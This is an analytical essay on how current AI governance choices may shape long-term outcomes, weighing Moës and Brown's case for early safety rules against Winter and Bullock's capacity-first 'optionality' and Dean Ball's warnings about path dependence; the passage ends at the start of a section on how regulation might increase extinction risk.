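# How present-day AI governance choices can shape long-term AI outcomes through funding, precedent and institutions

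## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

AI governance covers the choices that governments, regulators, standards bodies and companies make about funding, building, using and supervising artificial intelligence. Most of these choices concern systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or chatbots that answer customers. A number of researchers and officials hold that AI policies adopted now also affect how developers later build much more advanced AI and how governments supervise it, even when the policies were written only with current systems in mind. This more advanced AI includes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

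An official version of the claim appeared in California in 2025. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early choices about design and governance "can create enduring path dependencies that shape the evolution of critical systems". Their historical example was the internet, where early technical decisions persisted even as new risks emerged.

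Present-day AI governance could affect long-term outcomes through three channels. The first is funding, since policy changes which research questions receive money and people. Suppose a law requires any company that refuses someone a loan or a job by algorithm to give that person understandable reasons. A company whose most accurate model cannot supply reasons would then have a motive to pay for methods that can, and universities would soon be able to get grants to study the subject. Some of those methods may later help engineers examine a far more capable model.

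In the precedent channel, later policymakers reuse earlier wording and practice. Suppose a banking regulator requires that staff who did not build an AI credit model test it before a lender uses it. Years later, officials drafting a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need a definition of independent testing and copy the one from banking. In the institutional channel, an organisation carries over. Suppose a government opens a small institute to test chatbots, and its staff negotiate access with the companies and learn which tests give misleading results. When a dangerous model appears, the government already employs people who can examine it and need not recruit them during an emergency. Both cases are hypothetical, and in practice the channels would overlap, since the institute's staff may well write the text that later drafters copy.

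### Path dependence and lock-in

All of these stories assume that an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder. Social scientists call this path dependence, often without defining it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguished a broad use of the term, which means little more than "history matters", from a narrow one, in which each step in a direction makes the next step in that direction more likely and turning back harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

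Pierson borrowed an illustration from the economist Brian Arthur. An urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red draw therefore raises the chance that the next will be red. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, a further draw moves the share by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles, but no one can predict where from the starting position, because every final share, from almost no red to almost all red, is equally likely. Arthur concluded that a given subsidy for a technology is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early. Advocates of early AI policy like that conclusion, but the process that magnifies a small early push also makes it hard to predict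 where the push will lead.

Real institutions resemble the urn for reasons that Pierson took from Arthur and from the economic historian Douglass North. Setting up an arrangement is expensive, so those who have paid for it keep using it, and practice makes them better at it. It also becomes more useful as others adopt it. People who expect it to prevail prepare for it, which helps it prevail. A law that sorts AI systems into risk classes could have all these properties. Companies pay once for the staff and software to sort their products, lawyers and auditors learn the classes, and if a neighbouring country adopts the same classes, exporters don't have to sort their products again.

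Pierson observed that people develop skills, relationships and even political identities that fit existing policy, which makes leaving it much harder for them than it would have been at the start. An auditing firm that earns its living by certifying risk classes has a strong reason to lobby for them, whether or not they improve safety. With enough such firms, a rule can remain in force after the conditions that produced it have gone.

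The economists Liebowitz and Margolis had objected in 1995 that markets correct such mistakes where correction is possible, because an investor who spots a neglected but better option can buy into it and profit. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better public institution. Politicians facing re-election discount the distant future, voting rules make change hard, and legislators sometimes design agencies so that their opponents cannot undo them. Whoever changes course faces the drawbacks immediately, while a successor usually gets the benefit. This explains well why bad rules survive, but it is a weaker guide to action. Pierson conceded that knowing path dependence exists may not help policymakers who cannot recognise it beforehand, and that hypotheses about it are hard to test because there are few cases and many variables.

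Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which a choice becomes practically irreversible. Pierson thought that a self-reinforcing path need not end in lock-in. Change continues within bounds until something overwhelms whatever keeps the arrangement in place. A government can also occasionally move everyone at once, as the British government did with the metric system. Switching was fairly easy in that case, and the difficulty was getting everyone to do it together. AI law has already seen reversals. Colorado has repealed and replaced its AI statute, and the European Union amended its AI Act in 2026, as the legal references in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) show. Saying that early rules "lock in" the future of AI is therefore too strong as a general description. The claim doesn't depend on lock-in, because a repealed statute still makes some later choices easier if its replacement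 keeps the old definitions.

### Acting early and acting late

If early choices matter most, people make the most important choices when they know the least about the consequences. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Collingridge's best-known sentence on it, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it widely and build it into economic and social life. In 1908, for example, engineers and legislators could easily have changed the design and use of the motor car, but none of them could have foreseen its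 effect on city air.

AI policy has its own version, which Bengio and a large group of international experts called the "evidence dilemma" in a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capability. Bommasani and colleagues build on this idea. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) raises a concern similar to the second danger. It cites Pierson and warns that governance may respond too slowly to shape a trajectory before it becomes hard to change. Herrera presents the framework as conceptual and has not tested it against data.

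*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a strict dilemma. Collingridge did not think it was hopeless either. In the book, he recommends favouring decisions that people can later reverse or correct, rather than trying to predict better. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues favour rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. They also want officials to be able to revise or replace the thresholds that determine which companies a rule covers.

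This remedy conflicts with the hope that early policy will shape advanced AI, because a rule that is easy to revise is also easy for the next legislature to drop. Supporters of the claim want only good early choices to last, but they cannot tell in advance which choices will prove good. A partial solution is to make lasting only the parts of a policy that would be useful under many outcomes, such as trained staff or a duty to report incidents, and to leave the technical details open to revision.

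Politics limits the timing further. John Kingdon, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that a new policy needs three things to come together: a problem that people recognise, a workable proposal, and a political climate in which decision-makers want to act. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the chance to join them, called a policy window, as often fleeting. Kingdon built on an earlier theory of organisations. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recounts that in this theory people look for problems to fit their solutions as well as solutions to fit their problems. Attention usually moves on before anyone can design an answer from scratch, so the proposal that wins tends to be one that somebody had already prepared.

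Earlier rules are therefore useful whatever their legal force, because a legislature in a hurry can use their finished text. But a policy window explains only when a law can pass, not how long it will last, and windows can also open for repeal.

### What counts as a precedent

In the strictest legal sense, a precedent is a court decision that other courts must follow, normally lower courts in the same legal system. If a country's highest court ruled that a statutory right to be given reasons for decisions covers those made by algorithms, every lower court there would have to apply the ruling. A persuasive precedent is not binding. A judge in another country may adopt the ruling's reasoning if they find it sound, or may ignore it. In a third, still looser sense, a precedent is an older text from which someone drafting a new law or standard copies definitions, thresholds or a list of duties.

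Copying matters most for the claim about AI because it can spread rules across borders and industries, beyond any court's authority. In the lending example, the copied rule was a sector precedent, meaning a rule first set for AI in one industry and then used as a model elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had copying in mind when they wrote that California could provide a "blueprint" for others. They also reported that legislators elsewhere were debating bills similar to Colorado's original law, and that numerous states, beginning with California in 2018, had set consent or governance requirements for automated decisions with legal effects. However, similarity is weak evidence of copying, because two legislatures facing the same problem may write similar laws independently. A drafter who does copy a law may also keep its terms but omit the duty that gave them force.

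### The near-term and long-term debate

The claim took shape in an argument among AI researchers about what deserved their attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had expected machines to think at a human level before long. When that did not happen, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see grand forecasts as embarrassing. In the 2010s, the success of deep learning and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reopened the debate. The book argued that machines far more capable than people could threaten human survival.

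Presentists replied that such fears drew attention away from harms already under way. Kate Crawford of Microsoft pointed to discrimination by algorithms at work and in the courts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many futurists argued that so many people may live in the future that, if each of those lives counts equally, anything that alters the course of civilisation outweighs almost any present problem. Baum noted that this could sound harsh when the present problem was racial bias in prison sentences.

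Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived gap between near- and long-term concerns about AI a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they told people who cared about the long term to look at current work, because research directions, policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This is the claim in outline, and the three items roughly match the channels of funding, precedent and institutions. However, the paper is a two-page journal comment, and it claims only that such effects are possible.

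Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) raise a different objection in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, arguing that the labels themselves are confused. They say the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and the answers can vary independently. Researchers who treat the first two questions as one are liable to overlook the long-term effects of today's systems, such as an injustice that algorithms deepen until nobody can reverse it. A University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, gives a similar example, in which biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies lock in extreme inequality.

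Such cases, in which a present-day AI system directly does lasting damage to society, are easy to confuse with the governance claim. That claim concerns present-day policies that change how people build or supervise later, more capable systems. It could be true without such cases occurring, and vice versa.

By 2020, when Moës and Brown gave the claim as a reason to work on current AI policy, it could also help the two communities cooperate. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argued for an "incompletely theorized agreement" between them, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. For example, one side could support a law on algorithmic lending to protect today's borrowers, and the other could support it as practice for governing more advanced AI. This usefulness calls for some caution, because an argument that gives two opposed groups a reason to back the same bill will find supporters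 whether or not it is correct.

### Four conditions

The claim holds for a particular policy only if four things are all true. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

The policy must change something now. For example, a duty to explain loan refusals does nothing for research if lenders already gave reasons or can comply with a form letter. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the policy and what would have happened without it.

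The change must also last long enough to affect advanced AI. It can end early if a rule is repealed, a testing institute loses its budget, or engineers abandon the type of model that a research method was meant for.

To shape long-term outcomes, a present-day governance choice also has to affect the developers of advanced AI. A lending rule could govern banks for thirty years without changing anything at a frontier laboratory. It would matter there only if legislators copied it into a law that covers the laboratory, or if the laboratory's engineers adopted methods that the banks funded.

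Finally, the effect must be in the intended direction. A duty to give reasons might lead companies to fund research into what happens inside their models, or to fund software that writes plausible reasons with little connection to what happens there. If the second practice spread to frontier laboratories and lasted, the policy would have met the other three conditions but left supervisors worse off than if it had never passed.

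## The case for acting now, through rules or through capacity

People who want governments to act now believe that what a government has in place before transformative AI arrives will limit what it can do afterwards, and that putting anything in place takes years. They disagree about what to build first. Some want lawmakers to write safety requirements into the first AI laws, because later lawmakers will inherit them. Others want governments to build up staff, information and legal powers first, and to write requirements once they know what those should be.

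### Rules first

Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown argued for early rules in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020). Moës represented The Future Society, a civil society group, in Brussels. Brown handled US government affairs for the institute, a non-profit that works on threats of human extinction. Both worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. But Moës thought it was still too early to raise AGI with policymakers in Brussels, so they asked what critics of AGI could achieve through laws on ordinary AI.

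Their argument starts from the state of AI governance at the time. Governments, companies and other groups had published some eighty sets of AI principles, and a few governments were beginning to turn principles into binding law. The European Commission was about to issue a white paper and intended to have legislation within five years. Moës called such legislation "quite sticky" and thought the first law would probably "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve".

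Brown added that governments typically turn to a subject only once every five or perhaps ten years. Someone who arrives three years late with a brilliant idea will probably find that the government has already passed its main AI law. Moës thought legislators would be very unlikely even to reopen the discussion as long as the law benefited most people.

On this account, when legislators do return to a subject, they start from the old text. Moës said that they "almost copy pasted" existing passages on topics such as fairness and deception into later laws. Moës therefore wanted today's laws to mention robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions), corrigibility (letting people correct or stop the system) and value alignment (pursuing what people actually want). Even if safety advocates lost all their influence over the next ten or fifteen years, policymakers might still copy the safety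 section into the next law. Brown agreed that they would be unlikely to remove it.

Lawmakers also copy laws from abroad. According to Moës, the Commission was proud that legislators from countries such as Brazil, Japan and India came to translate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for debates at home. California had copied much of the GDPR into its own privacy act. Brown thought that the EU and California together had great influence over technology policy but was unsure how long that influence would last. Criticism of their privacy laws might lead other governments to legislate on AI first.

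Brown pointed out that every government with a research budget decides each year how much to spend on AI safety and how much on making AI more capable, so anyone who wants a different split regularly gets a new chance to argue for it. Unlike rules, these decisions aren't very sticky, since a legislature that raises a grant one year can cut it the next. But a cut doesn't undo what the grant has already paid for, such as a new method or a trained researcher.

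Getting involved now also gives safety specialists experience they will need later. When governments eventually face much more general AI, they will turn to advisers with ten, fifteen or twenty years' experience of regulating the field. A safety specialist who has stayed away until then "cannot just walk in and claim authority", Moës said. Those who take part but talk only about AGI may seem irrelevant and lose the chance to gain that experience. This reason for getting involved depends least on what any law contains, because advisers can learn from working on bad bills as well as good ones.

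Moës and Brown wanted early texts to be "evergreen", by which Brown meant long-lasting and able to adapt as AI changes. Some technology laws are so closely tailored to the problems of their day that they soon become outdated or harmful, while more adaptable ones last. The best result would be an evergreen text that directly covered AGI safety, but this would be rare. More often, early work would only help prepare for better policy later.

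They gave no example of evergreen wording. The interviewer suggested that AI "should be interpretable and robust and secure", and Brown replied that existing principles already largely covered this and that governments were now working out what it meant. General wording like this can survive many changes in technology because it commits nobody to anything specific. To enforce it, a regulator has to decide what counts as robust, and that more detailed rule will become outdated much faster than the general one. Moës had seen a similar problem in Brussels, where some people at policy workshops still believed that an AI would become explainable as soon as someone told its developer to make it so.

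Brown was more specific about liability, such as who is legally responsible when an autonomous car hits a school bus. He advised governments not to speed up AI adoption by giving it a blanket exemption from liability, because people would then hand decisions to algorithms without questioning them.

Brown also compared some coming AI decisions to the American decision to use nuclear weapons in 1945, which permanently changed nuclear policy. He said people may not recognise such decisions when they make them, and nobody can rerun history to see what a different choice would have done. If he is right, it is worth having safety advocates present at many decisions, but it would be very hard to show afterwards that they made a difference.

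If Brown was right about timing, a government that has passed a general AI law should leave it unchanged for at least five years. That already looks too long for the EU, which amended its AI Act two years after adopting it. Moës's claim about copying implies that the safety wording in a general AI law should reappear in its successor ten or fifteen years later, and not enough time has passed to check that.

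### The internet as evidence

Five years after the interview, Bommasani and colleagues made the importance of early design choices one of the eight principles in their report for California, and supported it with the history of internet security. The US Department of Defense built the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its designers chose protocols (the shared rules by which computers exchange data) that suited that community. An early warning came in 1976, when an article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security.

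In 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself from machine to machine, Morris could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected computers. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but policymakers did not pursue structural reforms to make the network safer. The internet then passed from a defence agency into commercial use. By 2002, it involved commercial service providers, private network owners, governments, copyright holders and a much larger public. Bommasani and colleagues judge that by then the security flaws "had effectively become locked in".

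Their cost estimates are hard to reconcile. They say the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but also that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP each year, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

This case shows that a technical choice can outlast the small, trusting community it suited, even after experts have warned about security for years, but we cannot tell from one case how often this happens. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a reasonable way to study such moments, but it leaves out early choices that engineers later reversed without much trouble.

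The case also does not show that an early law would have made the internet secure. Nobody knows what a security law passed in 1976 would have required, or whether it would have damaged the design that also made a global network possible. The choices that lasted were mostly engineers' decisions about protocols, so they are better evidence of path dependence in technology than in legislation. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

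The seat belt example helps explain when a late rule is a serious problem. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, decades after cars had become common. Even so, the official estimate is that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. A manufacturer can fit a belt without changing what the car does, but a more secure protocol helps only if many people adopt it. AI safety could resemble either case. A delay in making rules matters little if engineers can add effective safeguards to a finished model, but it may matter a great deal if safety depends on how a developer trains the model from the beginning.

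Winter and Bullock (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Radical Optionality*, they think that the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better than its 1992 attempt to regulate home taping, an effort the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They seem to be thinking of the internet's growth, while Bommasani and colleagues are concerned with its security, so both could be right.

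### Capacity first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, use "optionality" to mean a government's ability to choose well among many possible responses as AI develops. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating now and build up the ability to regulate competently if it becomes necessary.

The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
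2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption. The fourth makes the matter urgent, because a government that could assemble a competent agency in three months could safely wait. Their best support for the fourth assumption is that governments already have trouble hiring. Private companies sometimes pay AI specialists many times what a government can, and government recruitment is slow.

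Winter and Bullock reject the view that governments should leave AI to the market and existing law. They have some sympathy for it, and think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If transformative AI has military uses on a similar scale, governments will intervene sooner or later, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate clumsily. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who oppose all AI regulation usually assume AI won't become very powerful.

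They also reject the strict precautionary principle, which would forbid a risky activity until its developer proved it safe. Applying it would stop work on transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They argue that regulation can also do harm, that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. They admit that nobody can calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That rule gives limited reassurance about a technology that, by their own definition, would be comparable only to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

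Winter and Bullock object to milder rules written in advance because, they argue, governments predict technology badly and then find it hard to change course. They describe regulatory regimes as "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Moës had used the same observation in 2020 to argue for putting safety wording into the first laws, but Winter and Bullock see it as a reason to wait until someone knows what the wording should be.

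Enforcement is another difficulty. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will produce rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. Some commenters on the draft California report had the same worry about their state, and thought new guardrails might be ineffective or even counterproductive.

Most of the measures that Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments better information. Transparency laws make companies publish material about their models that outside researchers can examine. Reporting laws make companies send more sensitive material to a government office in confidence, and auditors could later check it. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.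 The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so even light information measures can be fragile.

Whistleblower protection would let employees disclose dangers that companies do not report. The law often protects employees who report a crime, but a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, protects certain disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only those made by employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

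Governments would also need people who can test models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law and give it a broader mandate and more money. The UK's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as the US center. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of experts from private companies whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Ideally, a government would hire more skilled people than its current rules require so that it could respond quickly if the situation changed.

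Definitions should be easy to update. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition as needed. They acknowledge that a definition an agency can change would be less reassuring to small companies than a fixed figure. Legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure those companies that the law would not reach them.

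Winter and Bullock also oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws because they want to keep choices open. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban, originally set to last ten years, from a budget bill. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Congress probably would not have repealed the ban or soon replaced the state laws with federal ones. Winter and Bullock's argument relies on policies being hard to change once adopted, which also worried Moës and Brown.

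The strategy is "radical" because its proponents think governments should accept almost any financial cost. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would be worth funding, because a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would repay the money many times over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends a related principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention.

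That principle is a good guide to which risks deserve attention, but it does not show that a particular measure is worth funding. Winter and Bullock's calculation includes the possibility that a measure succeeds or wastes money, but not that it does harm. If the same measure also had a 5 per cent chance of doing equally great harm, perhaps by helping a repressive government control AI, the expected benefit would disappear. Their case for nearly unlimited spending therefore holds only if the measures carry very little risk of serious harm.

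Winter and Bullock admit that an agency with new powers may start seeing problems that aren't there. They answer that reporting duties and hiring reforms are not powers that "lend themselves to abuse", and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Jack Clark of Anthropic supports all their recommendations but is less confident on this point. He writes in *Import AI 456* (2026) that a sufficiently motivated government can often turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

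Winter and Bullock worry about abuse of power, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They think the US government appears to have misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation with the Department of War. Yet they propose the White House as one of the supervisors for American agencies, and it is a poor safeguard against abuse by the executive branch itself.

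A related difficulty is that an agency with money and legal powers can still lose the people who know how to use them. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, a reader raised this problem for the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove the commission's members at will, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

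### Flexible institutions and their uncertain benefits

*AI & Policy 1/3*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for discussing how to do the most good), reached a similar conclusion by looking at British government. It begins with the fact that governments often make policy for futures they can't foresee. For instance, Britain's Climate Change Act sets carbon targets without fixing how to meet them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences.

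The post draws two lessons for policymakers. They should hold constant what should stay constant and leave the rest flexible, and they should give their successors the incentives and information to make good decisions. The author does not yet know what to hold constant for transformative AI and asks readers for ideas. That leaves the second lesson, which favours institutions over specific rules. Examples include an AI regulator with expert staff and some independence from ministers, like Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, and an independent check on military AI.

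The author also sees a danger in campaigning for rules aimed directly at transformative AI. Advocates would have to persuade officials that the technology could be extremely powerful, and those officials might pay more attention to the power than to the risk of losing control, and begin an arms race. But the post does not recommend waiting, since governments were already writing the strategies and creating the bodies that later decisions would build on.

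The post then lists a dozen objections to its own argument. Governments might adopt good practice anyway, and the campaign would then make no difference. Reformers might design the wrong institution, or one so powerful that politicians close it. Careful decisions are slower, so transformative AI might appear first in a country less able to handle it. And a government that decides well may benefit itself at other countries' expense.

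The central premise, that good institutions make good decisions, rests largely on the author's own experience and on governance reforms in developing countries, which suggest that no single design works everywhere. The author has "medium" confidence in the conclusion and suspects motivated reasoning, since it favours the policy areas the author knows best. The same suspicion applies to Moës and Brown, who worked in policy and urged more people to do so, and to Winter and Bullock, legal researchers who recommend building legal and regulatory capacity. Their agreement that the work is urgent is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no stake in it, though they may still be right.

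### Whether enough is known to legislate

Both approaches need legislation, since reporting duties and whistleblower protection are legal rules too. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone knows enough to write lasting requirements for AI systems themselves.

Suppose a legislature is considering a duty on frontier developers to keep their models correctable by people. Under Moës and Brown's approach, it would put the duty into law now, in general terms, and expect later legislatures to copy it. Under Winter and Bullock's approach, it would first require developers to tell a government office how they keep control of their models and what their tests have found. It would impose the duty itself only once officials had a clearer idea of what compliance involved.

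The argument for legislating now is that the aim is already clear, because we can think people should be able to correct AI without predicting how it will work in 2035. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a draft paper for readers already worried about transformative AI, similarly argues that governments can adopt concrete measures now to reduce the risks. Winter and Bullock, however, doubt that governments can anticipate which legal requirements will work. *AI & Policy 1/3* supports specific policies that are clearly beneficial, but predicts that few can be found at present.

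The two approaches overlap in practice. Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform tort law as soon as possible, so that AI companies have a stronger financial reason to prevent harm. Brown's advice on liability is similar. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and a court can decide what damage occurred and who should pay for it without the legislature having to predict how a future model works. Bommasani and colleagues stress early design choices, but most of the evidence-producing rules they favour are also supported by Winter and Bullock.

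A further compromise is an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require stronger security once a model could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Legislators would not have to predict when that would happen, but they would still have to choose a test for it and decide what developers must do next.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how soon lawmakers will get another chance to legislate on AI. If they return to it only every five to ten years, a law that covers only reporting could leave them feeling that they had dealt with AI, while the new agency gathered evidence that nobody acted on. Waiting does much less harm if they return every year or two, and they can also correct badly written requirements sooner.

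Winter and Bullock think dire risks could make stronger regulation politically inevitable. A hurried legislature tends to use whatever text is ready, so a government that puts capacity first has good reason to have its new experts draft possible requirements before an emergency, even if it does not yet enact them.

Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for going further. He wrote in 2026 that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on keeping options open because that seemed to be all that was possible. Such measures "are not enough", he wrote, and Claude Mythos Preview had helped to make both the power and the risks of AI "undeniable". This is a strong reason to reconsider a strategy of waiting for better evidence.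 But the discovery that a model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities makes a much clearer case for testing such models before release than for any particular standard they should have to meet.

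## The case that early rules do harm or will not matter

Some critics of early AI rules fear that mistakes in today's rules will still bind people when AI is far more powerful. Others expect early rules to hardly matter, because governments will respond to AI's effects as they appear, regardless of older laws.

These criticisms cannot both be fully right about the same rule. Suppose a country passes a law in 2026 that requires a licence to train any model above a certain size. If the legislature repeals the law in 2028 and nobody copies it, it will probably do little harm in the 2030s. But if the law still shapes the industry then, early rules matter a great deal, and so does the work of people who try to improve or stop them.

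Some early rules could do harm while others don't last long enough to matter, which would be the worst result for supporters of early action. Companies that profit from a badly designed rule will lobby to keep it. A good rule that prevents a future disaster may have no such defenders, since the people it would save don't know who they are. A government that passes five good early rules and five bad ones may therefore be left with mostly the bad ones.

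### The danger of lasting mistakes

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes most proposed AI rules. Yet in an interview recorded in September 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 per cent or more. He thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. He worries more about power, for example if one AI company became worth $50 trillion or if most people's work no longer mattered much.

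Ball said that "regulation invites path dependency", and his main example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Such models might be the best protection against a few companies holding all the power. If so, a law that suppressed them to prevent misuse would remove that protection. Ball also acknowledged that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. Nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble electricity utilities or the Standard Oil monopoly, and he fears that legislators who guess now will "bring about the world that we do not want".

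Models in 2025 could not learn new skills on the job as people can. Engineers might solve this by letting a model take in far more text at once, which would change little about how to govern it. Or they might let the model keep changing its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A law requiring safety tests before release would suit the first kind of model, but the second kind might behave differently within days of passing the test.

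Ball also objected to the compute threshold in California's SB 1047, an amount of training computation above which legal duties would have applied to a model. He wrote in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that this threshold was out of date before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, the law that followed, also uses a compute threshold, despite Ball's efforts to remove it. If he is right that the measure is a poor one, this is a small example of what he fears. But state senator Scott Wiener was behind both bills, so the example is weaker evidence about whether other lawmakers copy bad definitions.

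Ball expects interest groups to take over whatever powers a safety law creates. Nevada and Illinois had already barred chatbots from providing mental health services, and he saw these bans as therapists protecting their trade. If a state set up an office to oversee frontier laboratories, he thinks teachers' unions and actors would try to use it to protect jobs, leaving it less time for catastrophic risks. Unlike Winter and Bullock, Ball doubts that a central regulator would stay focused on its subject. In a later Hyperdimensional post, he wrote that the US government's recent actions against the AI industry had confirmed many of his fears.

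He does not want governments to do nothing. He said he would not recommend a costly policy on the strength of a picture of the future that he was only 60 or 70 per cent sure of. He prefers steps that nobody would regret whichever future arrives:

- Companies publish how they measure and reduce serious risks, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- Researchers study interpretability, or what actually happens inside a model when it produces an output.
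- Governments and companies strengthen defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Firms that rent out large amounts of computing power check who their customers are.

He also favours private supervisors for the frontier laboratories. The government would license and audit these supervisors, an arrangement he compares with bank supervision. His example of justified early action is the move by governments and companies to new cryptography, because quantum computers could break the old kind. In that case, engineers know the threat and how to stop it.

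A reader of Ball's essay pointed out that waiting also creates path dependence, because companies and investors can adapt to having no rules and then defend that situation. Ball predicts that AI politics will become coarser and less connected to reality, so legislators who wait may know better what to do but be less able to pass it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, added that AI will never stop changing long enough for anyone to understand it clearly, and that governments could learn from how modest early rules work in practice. This is a good reply if legislatures revise rules that work badly, which Ball doubts.

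Ball's change of mind about California's AI bills shows his method at its best. In 2024, he opposed SB 1047 because models could not yet reflect on their own reasoning and catch their mistakes, but he publicly promised to reconsider if they learned to. OpenAI soon released o1, a model that could, and a year later he supported SB 53. A legislature can't change position in a few weeks as one analyst can, because it needs a bill, votes and a governor's signature. Ball also noted that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But the bill was meant for rare disasters, so one year without one is weak evidence that the veto was harmless.

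### How safety rules could make AI less safe

A short-lived rule can also do harm. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes four ways this might happen, each as a short story.

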